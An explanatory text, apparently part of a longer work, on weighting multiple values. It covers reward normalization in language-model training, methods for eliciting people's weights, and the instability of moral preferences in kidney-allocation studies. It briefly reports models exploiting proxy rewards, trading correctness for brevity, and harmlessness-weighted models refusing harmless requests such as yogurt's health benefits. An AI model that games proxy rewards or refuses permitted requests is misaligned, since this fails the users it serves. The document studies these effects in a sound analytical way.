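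The smallest example from Liu and colleagues has two answers and two yes-or-no rewards, so each answer has a total of 0, 1 or 2. If the totals differ by d, the answers lie d/2 below and above their average, and the standard deviation is d/√2. Dividing each answer's deviation from the average by the standard deviation gives −0.71 and 0.71, whether d is 1 or 2. Liu and colleagues propose normalizing each reward separately and then adding the results.

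| Totals of the two answers | Signals if added first | Signals if normalized first |
|---|---|---|
| 0 and 1 | −0.71 and 0.71 | −0.71 and 0.71 |
| 1 and 2 | −0.71 and 0.71 | −0.71 and 0.71 |
| 0 and 2 | −0.71 and 0.71 | −1.41 and 1.41 |
| Equal | 0 and 0 | 0 and 0 |

If the rewards are added before they are normalized, an answer that meets both requirements gets no stronger a signal than an answer that meets only one. Normalizing each reward before adding them makes the signal for meeting both twice as strong as the signal for meeting one.

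The same arithmetic can also cancel the weights. Suppose correctness has a weight of 1 and brevity a weight of 0.25. Two answers that differ only in brevity have totals 0.25 apart, but adding the rewards before normalizing still produces signals of −0.71 and 0.71, the same as for two answers that differ only in correctness. Normalizing each reward separately before applying the weights gives brevity signals of −0.18 and 0.18. Larger groups have the same problem when every answer to a hard question is wrong, because only brevity then distinguishes the answers, and its weight doesn't affect the size of the signal.

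Normalizing each reward separately doesn't preserve every difference between answers. Liu and colleagues mention three answers, of which the first two meet one requirement and the third meets the other, so each answer's total reward is 1. They point out that each reward produces a signal when normalized separately. But the two signals are exact opposites, so they add up to zero when weighted equally.

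Liu and colleagues tested how well a 1.5-billion-parameter model uses external tools. Over five runs, normalizing each reward separately raised average accuracy from 30.2 to 32.8 percent and the share of correctly formatted answers from 76.3 to 80.7 percent. Leaving out the division by the standard deviation would also distinguish a total reward of 1 from a total of 2, but when they tried that, the model never learned the format.

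### Rewarding brevity only in correct answers

Liu and colleagues then trained models to solve mathematics problems in at most 4,000 tokens. An answer earned one point if it was correct and another if it stayed within the limit. The models learned to be brief much sooner than they learned to be correct. For a model with 1.5 billion parameters, the length reward reached its maximum within about 100 steps, while correctness dropped.

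The table shows how a larger model, DeepSeek-R1-7B, performed on AIME, a difficult mathematics competition. The last two rows use a conditioned reward, which gives credit for brevity only if the answer is correct.

| Training | Correct | Over the limit |
|---|---|---|
| None | 55.4% | 85.6% |
| Added first | 50.2% | 2.1% |
| Normalized first | 53.1% | 0.2% |
| Added first, conditioned reward | 53.3% | 29.2% |
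| Normalized first, conditioned reward | 57.7% | 12.3% |

With the plain length reward, normalizing first produced a better model on both counts than adding first. Any positive weights would rank that model higher, so the shortfall of the model trained by adding first is a failure of training. But both models were less accurate than before training, and Liu and colleagues tried to correct this by lowering the weight on length while keeping the weight on correctness at 1. Weights of 0.75 and 0.5 made little difference. The share of AIME answers over the limit shifted by 0.4 and 0.2 percentage points with adding first, and by 1.3 and 0.6 points with normalizing first. The share rose clearly only at a weight of 0.25.

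Liu and colleagues conclude that a model tends to pursue the easier reward whatever the weights are. The size of the trade-off between accuracy and length offers a simpler explanation for part of this. Adding the rewards first lowered accuracy by 5.2 points and brought an extra 83.5 percent of answers within the length limit. That change increases the weighted sum whenever the weight on length is above 5.2/83.5, or about 0.06. The lowest weight they tried was four times as high. The models were trained on problems other than those in AIME, so this threshold is only a rough guide, but it suggests that every weight in the experiment favoured shorter answers.

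The conditioned reward changes the formula. If c is 1 for a correct answer and l is 1 for a short one, the total becomes

c + w·c·l

Giving the length reward only for correct answers is an example of the product-term form that Keeney and Raiffa described. With a weight of 1, the plain sum gives one point to a short wrong answer and one point to a long correct one, while the conditioned version gives them zero and one. Combined with separate normalization, the conditioned version made the model more accurate on AIME than before training and still brought most answers within the length limit. On four other tests, accuracy was between 0.4 points lower and 1.9 points higher than with the plain length reward. Changing the weights also had more predictable effects, as lowering the weight on length from 1 to 0.25 steadily increased the share of long answers.

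Liu and colleagues overstate the effect of conditioning when they write that it forces the model to maximize the more important reward first. With w = 1, a model that solves 60 percent of the problems, always with long answers, has an average total reward of 0.60. A model that solves only 40 percent, always with short answers, has 0.80. The conditioned reward can therefore still favor brevity at the expense of correctness, although it gives correctness more relative weight than an unconditioned sum does.

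### Influence is weight times spread

Multiplying a value's scores by a constant has the same effect as multiplying its weight, as explained in the section on scales. *Swiss-Knife* (Karmakar, Parvatikar and colleagues, 2026) measured this effect in a system that steers a language model without retraining it. A small model proposes seven candidates for the next step of an answer, and three scorers rate them for helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness. The system divides each scorer's ratings by their spread among the seven candidates and adds them using the chosen weights. It then compares the candidates in pairs and picks one at random, with better candidates more likely to be picked.

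Without normalization, a scorer's influence on the ranking is its weight times the spread of its ratings. Harmlessness ratings varied about six times as much as honesty ratings. Karmakar and colleagues calculate that, at equal weights, the harmlessness scorer would have about 52 percent of the influence, helpfulness 39 percent and honesty 9 percent. To give the three equal influence without normalizing, a developer would have to put roughly 73 percent of the weight on honesty, and would need to know the spreads to work that out.

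They then turned off the normalization and compared the answers to 60 prompts at seven weight settings. All scores run from 0 to 1.

| Measure | With normalization | Without | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honesty | 0.660 | 0.414 | −0.246 |
| Quality | 0.792 | 0.596 | −0.196 |
| Safety | 0.963 | 0.971 | Within chance |

The calculated influence correctly predicts the order of the losses, with honesty falling most and safety spared. Two measures fell sharply and the third gained almost nothing, so the trade wasn't worthwhile under any plausible weights.

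But the unequal spreads of the three scorers can't be the whole explanation. At three of the seven settings, a single scorer had all the weight, so the others couldn't outweigh it, yet the results were still much worse without normalization. With all the weight on honesty, a combined measure of quality, safety and honesty was 0.780 with normalization and 0.573 without it, although the second figure comes from only half as many prompts. At equal weights, the figures were 0.800 and 0.603.

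Normalization in this system also keeps the scorers in proportion to the pairwise comparison results. Without it, the comparisons counted about 500 times as much as the scorers in the final choice, and the weights had almost no effect. Karmakar and colleagues acknowledge that they removed normalization everywhere at once, so they can't separate its two roles. The experiment is good evidence that terms with a large spread overwhelm terms with a small one, but it doesn't show how much harm the 9 percent share would do by itself.

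The same difficulty can arise when training an image generator. *APEX* (2026) describes a generator with four equally weighted rewards, one of them for legible text in the picture. The text reward varied the most and dominated training, which the paper calls variance hijacking. A method that normalized each reward and adjusted the weights during training lowered text accuracy from 0.88 to 0.83 but scored higher on the three measures of visual quality and human preference. These are single runs, and we can't tell from the equal weights alone whether that exchange was worth making.

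### Weights that hardly steer

Normalization in *Swiss-Knife* gave each scorer influence that matched its weight, but it didn't give users much control. Across seven settings, the rank correlation between requested weights and achieved scores was only 0.21 (1 is perfect agreement), which could easily be chance. Putting all the weight on honesty produced an honesty score of 0.649, lower than the 0.694 reached by two settings that split the weight between harmlessness and one other scorer. The combined measure varied by 0.028 across the settings, about as much as it did for an ordinary model that ignored the weights. Karmakar and colleagues conclude that once all three scorers contribute, the weights fine-tune the result within a small range.

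If a model's behaviour changes little when the weights change, that isn't necessarily a fault. The ruler in the drawing often keeps touching the same option as it turns. In *Many Preferences, Few Policies*, Kim, Moondra and colleagues (2026) prove that a model optimized for one set of weights can be nearly optimal for many others. They use this to assemble small collections of models that contain, for every user, a choice with a near-best weighted total. But two options with nearly equal totals can differ greatly on one value, as the care robot's 10 hours showed. Kim and colleagues also warn that weights of 0.75 and 0.25 may not produce the behaviour intended by someone who considers helpfulness three times as important as harmlessness. They suggest letting people compare a few finished models instead.

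Lee, Cho and Park got a much clearer response in *Which Preferences to Train On?* (October 2026), where they wrote the weights into the prompt, as in "Be 80% harmless, 20% helpful", and rewarded the model according to the same weights. When they asked it what animals one can hunt for fun, the model listed deer, ducks and other game with full weight on helpfulness. At equal weights, it added advice about licences and local laws. With full weight on harmlessness, it refused to answer.

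The model's range of behaviour depended on the weights used in training. Lee and colleagues first used mostly weights that counted both rewards about equally. This worked well for harmlessness and helpfulness, but for humour and helpfulness it left the model with a narrow range of trade-offs. Using more unequal weights restored the range. The rewards and the weighted sum stayed the same, so the narrow range was a failure of training. Their solution continually shifts training towards the weights on which the model currently performs worst. Their single model took about 9 hours to train on one graphics processor and matched or outperformed eleven models trained separately for different weights, which took 102 hours.

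The two systems are hard to compare because they use different models, rewards and measures. The difference in their results is probably due in part to optimization strength. Training on the weighted reward can change a model's whole way of answering, whereas *Swiss-Knife* can only choose among seven candidates that a small model proposes. Lee and colleagues state that their guarantee covers only the supported compromises, so a compromise in a dent may stay out of reach however well the model learns to follow its weights.

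Steering also requires rewards that conflict. Lee and colleagues found that reward models for harmlessness and helpfulness put a pair of answers in the same order only 26 percent of the time, so raising one reward usually lowered the other. For the quality and faithfulness of summaries, the figure was about 44 percent, which is close to chance. With one scorer of summary quality, the language model wrote nearly identical summaries at all weights, and even separately trained models differed only slightly.

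### Rewards as stand-ins for values

The rewards in all these experiments are proxies for values. Token count stands in for conciseness, and a reward model's output for harmlessness. A model can therefore lose something people care about even when every reward rises, and a lower reward doesn't necessarily make the model worse for anyone.

Lee and colleagues found an example in their own training. With most of the weight on harmlessness, some of their models refused to list the health benefits of yogurt. The harmlessness reward model gave these refusals high scores, while a second harmlessness scorer that wasn't used in training penalized them. Reweighting wouldn't correct this, because more weight on that reward produces more refusals. Their humour reward has a similar weakness, as it scores brief, casual replies higher than long explanations, whether or not they are funny.

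Lee and colleagues also used the second set of scorers to re-rate the answers from every method they compared. Their method stayed ahead. Although another method, trained to reach target scores on the original reward models, had done well on those scores in training, it fell far behind when re-rated.

In *Swiss-Knife*, a single language model rated all the answers for quality, safety and honesty, so the drop of 0.246 in honesty is a drop in that model's ratings. This judge belongs to the same Qwen2.5 family as the model that the system steers, so the two may share blind spots. Karmakar and colleagues list their reliance on one family of judges as a limitation.

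## Experiments on people: weights depend on how the question is asked

The developers of the language models above chose their weights themselves, and often made them equal. A developer who wants a system to follow other people's priorities has to ask those people for weights or infer the weights from their choices. Decision analysts call this elicitation and have four main ways of doing it.

Suppose someone is looking for a flat and cares about the rent and the distance to work. Rents range from €600 to €1,500 a month and distances from 5 to 15 km. These ranges come from an experiment in *Anchoring Bias in the Tradeoff Procedure Within Multi-Attribute Value Theory* (Sun, Kroesen and Rezaei, 2026). Each score rises linearly from 0 for the worst level to 1 for the best. The answers in this example are invented.

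- **Direct importance rating.** "The less important attribute gets 10 points. How many does the other one deserve?" The person gives distance 10 and rent 20, so the weights are one third and two thirds.
- **Swing weights.** "Imagine a flat that costs €1,500 and is 15 km from work. Which would you first raise from its worst level to its best? If that improvement counts 100, what does the other one count?" The person picks rent and gives distance 50.
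- **Trade-off question.** "One flat costs €1,500 and is 5 km from work. Another is 15 km away. At what rent would you like them equally?" The person says €1,050. A saving of €450, half the range of rents, makes up for the whole range of distances, so distance has half the weight of rent.
- **Weights inferred from choices.** The person prefers a flat at €1,000 and 10 km to one at €900 and 13 km, but would take the farther one at €800. Three kilometres are therefore worth between €100 and €200. More choices would narrow this down, and researchers can also collect ratings of many flats and calculate which weights fit them best.

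All four answers are compatible. The trade-off answer puts a kilometre at €45, the weights from the ratings and swings give the same figure, and the choices put it between €33 and €67.

### What a wider range demands

Now suppose the search also turns up flats as far as 25 km from work. The range of distances doubles from 10 to 20 km, and if the analyst rescales the scores to run from 0 to 1 again, a kilometre adds half as much to the score as before. The person's feelings about commuting haven't changed, so the weight on distance has to double relative to the weight on rent, as the section on scales explained. Distance and rent go from weights of 1 to 2 to equal weights. If the weights have to add up to 1, the new weight of a value whose range has grown by a factor T is

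T·w / (T·w + 1 − w)

With w = 1/3 and T = 2, that gives 1/2. If the scores follow a curve, T is how many times larger the span of scores becomes on the old curve, so doubling the range may require less than doubling the weight.

Someone who keeps saying that rent is twice as important has unknowingly cut the value of a kilometre from €45 to €22.50. A weighted sum with those weights would now pick the flat at €900 and 13 km over the one at €1,000 and 10 km, even though the person chose the second.

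### Students who kept their weights

Gabrielli and von Winterfeldt (1978), in *Are Importance Weights Sensitive to the Range of Alternatives in Multiattribute Utility Measurement?*, tested whether people make this correction. They asked 24 psychology students, 20 of whom gave usable answers, to rate the importance of six attributes of apartments and six attributes of sites for a gas plant. The students then repeated both tasks with a different range for one attribute. For apartments, the number of break-ins per year ran from 0 to 20 in one version and from 0 to 15 in the other. The researchers told the students to take ranges into account.

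In 40 reassessments, the weight moved in the right direction 19 times, in the wrong direction 16 times and not at all 5 times. Most of the moves in the right direction were too small. But the required changes were also small, typically 0.01 to 0.05, so random variation could easily have hidden a weak tendency to adjust.

A second experiment, with 69 students, used a much larger change and a much simpler task. The experimenter described three cars by weight and miles per gallon, and gave mileage twice the importance of weight. In the scenario, every car's mileage then doubled, from 10, 20 and 30 to 20, 40 and 60, which made the correct importance ratio 4 to 1. Of the 34 students asked whether the ratio should change, 24 said no and 5 gave the right answer. The other 35 were told that it should change, and 14 of them changed it in the wrong direction.

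That second result is weaker evidence than it looks. The experimenter's scores treated every extra mile per gallon as equally valuable, but a driver who cares about saving fuel would not. Over 10,000 miles, going from 10 to 30 miles per gallon saves 667 gallons, while going from 20 to 60 saves only 333. A student who reasoned this way would have been right to lower the weight on mileage. Gabrielli and von Winterfeldt also suspected that their own wording had confused people. These explanations account less well for the 24 students who saw no need for any change.

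### Better questions, smaller errors

Von Nitzsch and Weber (1993), in *The Effect of Attribute Ranges on Weights in Multiattribute Utility Measurements*, found that people adjusted their weights too little when the range of an attribute changed. This happened both when people stated ratios of importance directly and when a regression inferred the weights from their judgments, though the regression came closer to the required change. Von Nitzsch and Weber also developed an index of adjustment from 0 (none) to 1 (full). According to Monat, their results ranged from 0.17 to 0.75, with a mean of 0.34.

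Fischer (1995), in *Range Sensitivity of Attribute Weights in Multiattribute Value Models*, ran two experiments on importance ratings, swing weights and trade-off questions. In one task, as Baron (2000) describes it in *Measuring value tradeoffs*, jobs had starting salaries between $25,000 and $35,000 and offered either 10 to 20 vacation days or 5 to 25, depending on the version. When people rated importance, doubling the range of vacation days didn't raise the weight people gave them. Monat gives an index of 0.12 for importance ratings, 0.62 for swing weights and 0.63 to 0.78 for trade-off questions.

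Fischer attributes the differences to how much each task makes people compare amounts of one attribute with amounts of another. Trade-off questions require this comparison, but people can rate importance without thinking about amounts at all.

With an index of 0.62, the wrong option can still rank first. When Monat applied this index to the example of the three cars whose prices differ by only $200, the weight on price fell only to 0.51 instead of 0.18, and the Cavalier still beat the much better Accord, by 5.07 points to 4.94. People also tend to prefer the worse question. Of Monat's participants, 67 percent preferred rating importance and 21 percent preferred swing weights. Monat takes this as a reason to keep the ratings and fix the scales in advance, but Weber and Borcherding (1993), in *Behavioral influences on weight judgments in multiattribute decision making*, concluded from much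 the same evidence that analysts should stop using importance ratings.

The weights from trade-off questions also depend on which attribute the analyst picks as the yardstick for the others. Sun and colleagues measured this effect in 336 people from six European countries. If the yardstick is the most important attribute, usually rent, the person starts at the highest rent and lowers it until the saving matches a full improvement in, say, distance to work. People who adjust from a starting point tend to stop too early, which here makes the saving too small and gives distance too little weight. If the yardstick is the least important attribute, the person instead improves the distance from its worst level until the gain matches a full improvement in the yardstick. Stopping early then makes a small gain in distance look as good as the whole range of the yardstick, which gives distance too much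 weight.

| Attribute, by the person's own ranking | Most important as yardstick | Least important as yardstick | Both combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most important | 0.592 | 0.553 | 0.581 |
| Middle | 0.272 | 0.331 | 0.299 |
| Least important | 0.135 | 0.116 | 0.116 |

For someone who ranks rent first and distance second, these averages make 10 km worth roughly €410 a month with one yardstick and €540 with the other. The differences for individuals were sometimes far larger, and one person's weight for the middle attribute changed by 0.66.

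Sun and colleagues recommend combining the two sets of answers so that their opposite errors partly cancel. Each combined weight does lie between the two original weights or match one of them, but that would happen whatever caused the difference, because the combined weights are calculated from the same answers. With three attributes, the formula even guarantees that the least important attribute's combined weight equals its weight from the second yardstick. The result shows that the yardstick affects the weights, but it can't show that the combined weights are closer to what people want, since nobody knows the true weights.

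### Choices that shift with the range

Inferring weights from what people choose, instead of asking them for numbers, might avoid these problems. For this to work, the exchange rate implied by their choices should stay the same whatever other options are available.

*Range-Dependent Attribute Weighting in Consumer Choice* (Somerville, 2022) tested this in a laboratory with real products. Its supplement lists 20 pairs, such as packs of 8 and 16 razor blades. Participants could buy the better version, the simpler one or nothing. About one participant in five won $80, and one of the winner's decisions might be carried out.

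In the model behind the experiment, a product of quality q (measured in dollars) and price p is worth

g(range of q)·q − g(range of p)·p

where g is the weight that an attribute gets when it has a certain range. For a buyer with a constant exchange rate, g is the same for every range. Raising either price then can't make this buyer more likely to buy something. But if g falls as the range grows, a higher price for the 16 blades makes each dollar count for less, and the 8 blades start to look cheap.

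The choices fitted that pattern. Price increases that widened the range of prices led to more purchases. Somerville estimates that adding a seemingly irrelevant option made the average participant willing to pay about 17 percent more. In this model, that corresponds to a fall of about 15 percent in the weight on price relative to quality. This is the same error as keeping an importance rating fixed while the range grows, because in both cases a wider range reduces the value of each unit.

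The effect doesn't always go in that direction. In *Range Effects in Economic Choice*, Bondi, Csaba and colleagues (2025) asked 1,603 people to rank four work contracts. Two were the same for everyone who saw a given kind of contract. In the simple version, one of these paid 2.20 for 9 tasks and the other paid 2.70 for 12. The remaining two contracts were clearly the best and the worst, and were there only to widen the range of either the pay or the number of tasks. In the simple version, the wider range had no detectable effect on how people ranked the two fixed contracts. But the attribute with the wider range gained weight when two more kinds of task made the contracts more complex, and when people ranked simple contracts under time pressure.

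Bondi and colleagues suggest that people with too much to consider focus on whatever varies most. They had expected simple choices to show the opposite effect, as Somerville's did, but did not find it. A developer who infers weights from choices therefore can't apply a standard correction for range, because even the direction of the error depends on how complicated the choice is.

Some older results are more encouraging. Baron reports that he and Beattie asked people to rate options with two attributes, and that for several pairs of attributes the exchange rates didn't depend on the ranges. Monat lists their study among those in which people failed to adjust. But an exchange rate in the original units should stay the same when the ranges change, so on Baron's account those people answered correctly. The exceptions were attributes such as exam grades, whose meaning depends on how widely they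 vary. However, other researchers found range effects even for plain quantities such as the distance from an apartment to campus.

### Splitting a value, and choosing against matching

Weights can depend on how the values are listed as well as on their ranges. Suppose a person gives rent and location equal weight, and the analyst then replaces location with three entries: distance to work, distance to shops and noise. The three new weights should add up to the old weight of location. If the person instead weights all four entries equally, location rises from 50 to 75 percent of the total, even though the person's priorities haven't changed.

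Real people usually do this too, but to a lesser degree. Weber, Eisenführ and von Winterfeldt reported in 1988 that people give a value more total weight when the analyst divides it into parts, and Weber and Borcherding included this splitting effect in their review of influences on weights. The effect gives whoever draws up the list some power over the outcome. A committee that describes safety in five items and privacy in one will tend to get a system that puts safety further ahead of privacy than the people it asked would have wanted.

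Tversky, Sattath and Slovic found in the same year that people weigh attributes differently when they choose between two options than when they match them. In one problem, one road safety programme would leave fewer people dead than another but cost more. Most people who chose between the two preferred the programme that saved more lives. Others saw the problem with that programme's cost left blank and filled in the figure that would make the two equally good. Almost all named a figure below the cost given in the choice version, which implies that they considered the programme too expensive at that cost. The more important attribute counts for more in choosing than in matching, which researchers call the prominence effect.

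Even two matching questions about the same options can yield different weights. Baron asked 53 people two questions about a CD player that costs $90 at a shop an hour and a half away and $110 at a shop half an hour away. When asked how much they would pay to avoid the longer trip, they valued the extra hour at $16 on average. When the question started from the nearer shop and asked how far they would travel to save the $20, their answers valued an hour at $40. Since the actual price difference is $20, the distant shop is the better choice if an hour is worth $16, and the near shop is better if it is worth $40. One plausible reason for the gap is that people demand more for giving something up than they would pay to get it, and each question treats a different shop as the starting point.

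Baron also asked about a television at three times the price. People now valued the same hour of travel at $29 on one question and $76 on the other, almost twice as much as before. They seem to judge a saving as a proportion of the price, although the hour of travel is the same whatever they are buying.

### Do people have weights to report?

On one reading of these results, people have exchange rates and bad questions distort them. Gabrielli and von Winterfeldt suggest that when people rate importance, they may have a plausible range in mind, such as the rents they know from their own city, and give the weight that suits it. They then have no reason to change their answer when an experimenter removes a few apartments from a list. Beattie and Baron found stable exchange rates, which also supports this reading.

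If the range people have in mind is the right one for their weights, then weights collected for that range should describe their preferences better than weights collected for other ranges. Von Nitzsch and Weber tested this prediction and found that it failed. Monat objects that they never asked people which levels they would call excellent or terrible, so the experiment may have missed the range that mattered.

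Slovic defended the other reading, that people often construct their preferences while they answer. Someone who has never traded travel time for money may know that both matter, and roughly which matters more, but have no exchange rate in mind. The wording of the question, the starting point and the other options then help them form one. The two prices for an hour at the CD shop and the effect of an option that nobody wants both fit this view well.

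The experiments leave open the possibility that people hold firm views about some exchange rates and improvise others. They also show that getting the same answer twice isn't enough to establish that a weight exists, because importance ratings are most stable when people ignore the range the ratings are supposed to reflect.

If each question distorts a real weight in a known direction, a developer can estimate the weight by asking several questions with opposite errors. If people instead construct the weight when asked, a better procedure can help them think, but another careful procedure might lead them to a different, equally considered answer.

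### How much care can achieve

Sun and colleagues note that explaining a bias to people, or paying them for accuracy, has often had limited effect on their reliance on a starting point, while changing the structure of the task has worked more consistently. Baron and Greene changed the structure by giving people no ranges. Their participants named an amount of tax and a percentage loss of land for national parks that would be equally bad, which reduced the insensitivity to quantity more than an ordinary trade-off question did.

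Another approach is to show people where their answers conflict. Someone might judge that losing sight in one eye is half as bad as going blind, and that going blind is half as bad as dying. Together these imply that losing sight in one eye is a quarter as bad as dying, but people who are asked for that comparison directly give answers that don't fit. Baron reports that participants who had to resolve such conflicts raised no serious objections, and that different methods were then more likely to agree. The participants might still have settled on other numbers if the conflicts had come up in a different order.

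Errors of this size often do no harm when there are few options. In Gabrielli and von Winterfeldt's first experiment, using the students' faulty weights instead of the corrected ones changed the best of the five options in only 3 of 40 cases. Such errors matter more in a wide search, because a small change in nearly equal weights can move all of the care robot's 10 hours from one value to the other. In Sun and colleagues' experiment, changing the yardstick moved the average weight of the middle attribute by 0.06.

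## Repeated surveys and refused trade-offs: whether people's weights are stable

People can also give different answers when the question stays the same. Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024) tested this in *On The Stability of Moral Preferences* by giving the same people the same moral choices in up to ten sessions over two weeks. In each session, participants saw 60 pairs of fictional kidney patients and chose which patient in each pair should receive the only available kidney.

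In the first study, the patients differed in how many decades of life they would gain, how many children depended on them, how much they drank before their diagnosis and how many serious crimes they had committed. The second study used years of life gained, elderly dependents, years on the waiting list, working hours after the transplant and obesity. Six pairs appeared in every session, once in the first study and twice in the second. The researchers shuffled the order of the patients and their features to make these pairs hard to recognize. They recruited 30 people for the first study and 82 for the second, and analysed only the answers of the 19 and 52 who gave at least half of the 600 requested.

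Boerstler and colleagues define stability as the percentage of times a person gave their more common answer to the same choice between two patients. It can't fall below 50 percent, and someone who answered 20 repetitions by coin toss would average about 59 percent. On the three easy pairs, where nearly everyone agreed, stability was about 99 percent in both studies. On the four pairs that divided participants, people departed from their usual answer 10 to 14 percent of the time. The paper's abstract gives 10 to 18 percent, but its tables support only the lower part of that range. Someone who gives their usual answer 86 percent of the time will contradict themselves about 24 percent of the time when asked twice, since 2 × 0.86 × 0.14 = 0.24.

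Answers were least stable for a pair in which one patient would gain 25 years of life and had two elderly dependents, while the other would gain 20 years and had one dependent. The second patient had also waited two years longer and would be able to work 20 more hours a week. People varied a lot on pairs like this, and some chose each patient about equally often. Only 5 of the 52 participants in the second study answered all six pairs the same way every time.

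Haste doesn't explain the changes. On one hard pair, unusual answers took an average of 13.7 seconds, compared with 9.1 for usual ones. Participants in the second study also had to confirm every choice, and they corrected their choice in fewer than 2 percent of trials. The number of differences between the patients doesn't explain much either, because one of the easy pairs differed on all five features, like the hard pairs.

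Close calls explain the unstable answers better. Boerstler and colleagues estimated each person's weights and used them to calculate a weighted total for every patient. On the hard pairs, answers were less stable when the two patients' totals were closer (the rank correlation between stability and the gap in totals was 0.54). This figure may be inflated, because they estimated the weights partly from the same answers whose stability they were measuring.

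People's weights are hard to measure because people change their answers on close calls, which are the choices that reveal the most about the exchange rate between values. When one of two patients is better in every respect, choosing between them reveals nothing about that rate.

### Comparing a person's sessions

Boerstler and colleagues also fitted a separate model to each person's answers in each session. They calculated how often two models picked the same patient across all possible pairs of patients (5.76 million in the second study), but they didn't count how many people's models changed.

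| Models compared | First study | Second study |
|---|---|---|
| Same person, different sessions | 80.9% | 79.6% |
| Different people | 75.2% | 73.4% |
| A fixed rule, different sessions | 88.3% | 88.6% |

The last row comes from artificial participants who applied the same lexicographic ordering to every pair. Their models still disagreed on more than 11 percent of pairs, because 60 answers are too few to determine a model exactly. So more than half of the disagreement between a real person's sessions would arise even if that person were perfectly consistent.

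That leaves a gap of 7 to 9 points, which Boerstler and colleagues take as evidence that people change how they decide. But random variation around fixed weights would also lower the agreement. A lexicographic rule may also be easier to recover from 60 answers than the rule a real person uses. The models confirm that people's answers are unstable, but not that their weights change.

### A change of mind or noise

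In *Moral Change or Noise?*, Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025) tried to distinguish moral change from noise with a larger sample. They recruited 1,410 people for up to five sessions, usually about two days apart, and analysed the 404 who gave valid answers in at least three. The patients now had eight features, and six pairs of patients appeared twice in every session.

People departed from their usual answer 6 to 20 percent of the time, depending on the pair. Answers were most stable when one feature favoured one patient and seven favoured the other. Answers to close calls were again less stable, even though this time the researchers estimated the weights only from pairs they didn't repeat.

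Someone with fixed weights who decides close calls more or less at random should give unstable answers, but the models fitted to their sessions should be fairly similar. If a person's weights are changing, the models should differ too. Keswani and colleagues therefore measured the stability of both the answers and the models, and split the participants at the median of each.

| Answers | Models | People | What happened across sessions |
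|---|---|---|---|
| Stable | Stable | 147 | They relied more and more on their most important feature |
| Stable | Unstable | 49 | They did the same, but began with a wider mix of features |
| Unstable | Stable | 55 | They kept using many features, with little change |
| Unstable | Unstable | 153 | The importance they gave to each feature shifted a lot |

These numbers don't show how many people changed their minds and how many were merely inconsistent. Splitting a group at the median labels about half of it unstable, however stable everyone is. People who rely on fewer features over time may have settled on what matters to them, or they may be tired. The 153 people in the last row may have been revising their weights or answering carelessly, and they did spend less time on each pair than the 55 in the row above. Keswani and colleagues conclude that choices alone can't separate the two causes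 in an individual, and they recommend asking people for their reasons.

The timing of the changes can partly distinguish noisy answers from drifting weights. If the weights are fixed and the answers are noisy, a person's answers should differ as much after one day as after ten, whereas drift should make them differ more over time. The agreement between a person's models fell as the time between sessions grew, but the correlation was only −0.12, so elapsed time explains little of the instability. Weights may change more over months or years than over two weeks.

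Keswani and colleagues also trained AI models to predict the participants' choices. A small neural network trained on one person's answers had an error rate 16 percentage points higher for people whose answers and models were both unstable than for people stable on both measures. The gap was 5 points for a version of the language model GPT-2 trained on everyone's answers, but that model made more errors in every group.

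Noise alone could produce these gaps, because no model can predict random choices, but constant noise wouldn't make predictions worse over time. For the 153 most unstable people, the neural network's errors clearly increased with the number of questions since training, for three of the four training sessions. This suggests that some of them were changing how they decided, unless they were becoming more careless.

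### Averaging the answers or following the newest

A developer has to know why someone's estimated weights vary between surveys, because a good remedy for noise works badly when the person has changed their mind. Suppose a researcher estimates someone's weight on compliance in ten sessions, and random variation throws each estimate off by about 0.1. The table compares three ways of combining the estimates. The last column gives the additional error if the person's true weight rose from 0.40 to 0.60 after the fifth session.

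| Method | Typical error from noise | Additional error after the change |
|---|---|---|
| Average all ten estimates | 0.03 | 0.10 |
| Use only the newest | 0.10 | 0 |
| Move 30% of the way to each new estimate | 0.04 | 0.03 |

If the weight never changed, following the newest answer triples the error. If it did change, averaging gives a weight of 0.50, which the person never held. The method in the last row does reasonably well in both cases, but someone has to choose the 30 percent, and the best figure depends on how often people change their minds. Keswani and colleagues recommend giving newer answers more weight when the change is genuine, and using training methods that tolerate noise when it is not genuine.

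Some changes call for neither remedy. A tired person's newest answers may be their worst, so a developer might prefer the earlier ones. Someone who is indifferent between two patients may pick a different one each time without having inconsistent values. Boerstler and colleagues point out that the patients aren't indifferent, so a system that allocates kidneys still needs a fair way to decide such cases.

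### How a small change in weight moves the whole budget

The strength of the optimization determines how much harm unstable weights can do. In the earlier example of the care robot's 10 hours, lowering the weight on compliance from 0.51 to 0.49 moves all the hours to autonomy if each hour adds the same value, but only 4 percent of them if value grows with the square root of the hours.

In general, if h hours produce a score of h^a and the weights are nearly equal, a small change Δ in one weight moves a share of the budget of about

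Δ/(1 − a)

For a square root, the change in the budget is therefore twice the change in the weight, and for h^0.9 it is ten times the change in the weight. This multiplier grows without limit as the returns get closer to constant, although the robot can't move more than the whole budget.

| Score from h hours | Compliance at 0.51 | Compliance at 0.49 | Budget moved |
|---|---|---|---|
| √h | 5.2 hours | 4.8 hours | 4% |
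| h^0.9 | 6.0 hours | 4.0 hours | 20% |
| h^0.99 | 9.8 hours | 0.2 hours | 96% |
| h | 10 hours | 0 hours | 100% |

These figures assume that the robot finds the exact optimum. With constant returns and the training penalty described earlier, where a larger η means stronger optimization, the same change in weight moves 3 percent of the budget on average at η = 1, 31 percent at η = 10 and 90 percent at η = 100.

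When optimization is strong, it can take many sessions for averaging to give reliable results. Suppose someone's true weight on compliance is 0.51 and each session's estimate is typically off by 0.05. If the robot maximizes the total with constant returns and follows the newest estimate, it mistakenly spends all its time on autonomy after 42 percent of the sessions. Averaging ten sessions lowers the chance of this mistake to 26 percent, and averaging 100 lowers it to about 2 percent.

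Such mistakes lower the total only slightly, because the robot confuses the two values only when they are almost equally important. By the person's true weights, choosing wrongly lowers the total from 5.1 to 4.9. But one option leaves a patient with no autonomy and the other leaves a patient with no treatment, and the person may well object to both, as with the corner solutions discussed earlier.

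### Values that people refuse to trade

Some people won't give a weight because they reject the trade. In *Protected Values*, Baron and Spranca (1997) studied values that people refuse to exchange for others, especially for money. They propose that these values come from rules about what a person may do, and not just from judgments about outcomes. For example, someone who protects forests may refuse to buy shares in a logging company even if the purchase would have no effect on any forest. Lim and Baron found that people with such a value also tend to say that destroying a large forest is no worse than destroying a small one.

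If a designer takes literally a person's refusal to trade off a value, that value needs an infinite weight. One respondent with an infinite weight would then determine the survey average, whatever everyone else answered. If two infinite weights favor opposite outcomes, the total is undefined. Iliev, Sachdeva and colleagues doubt that infinite utility is even coherent.

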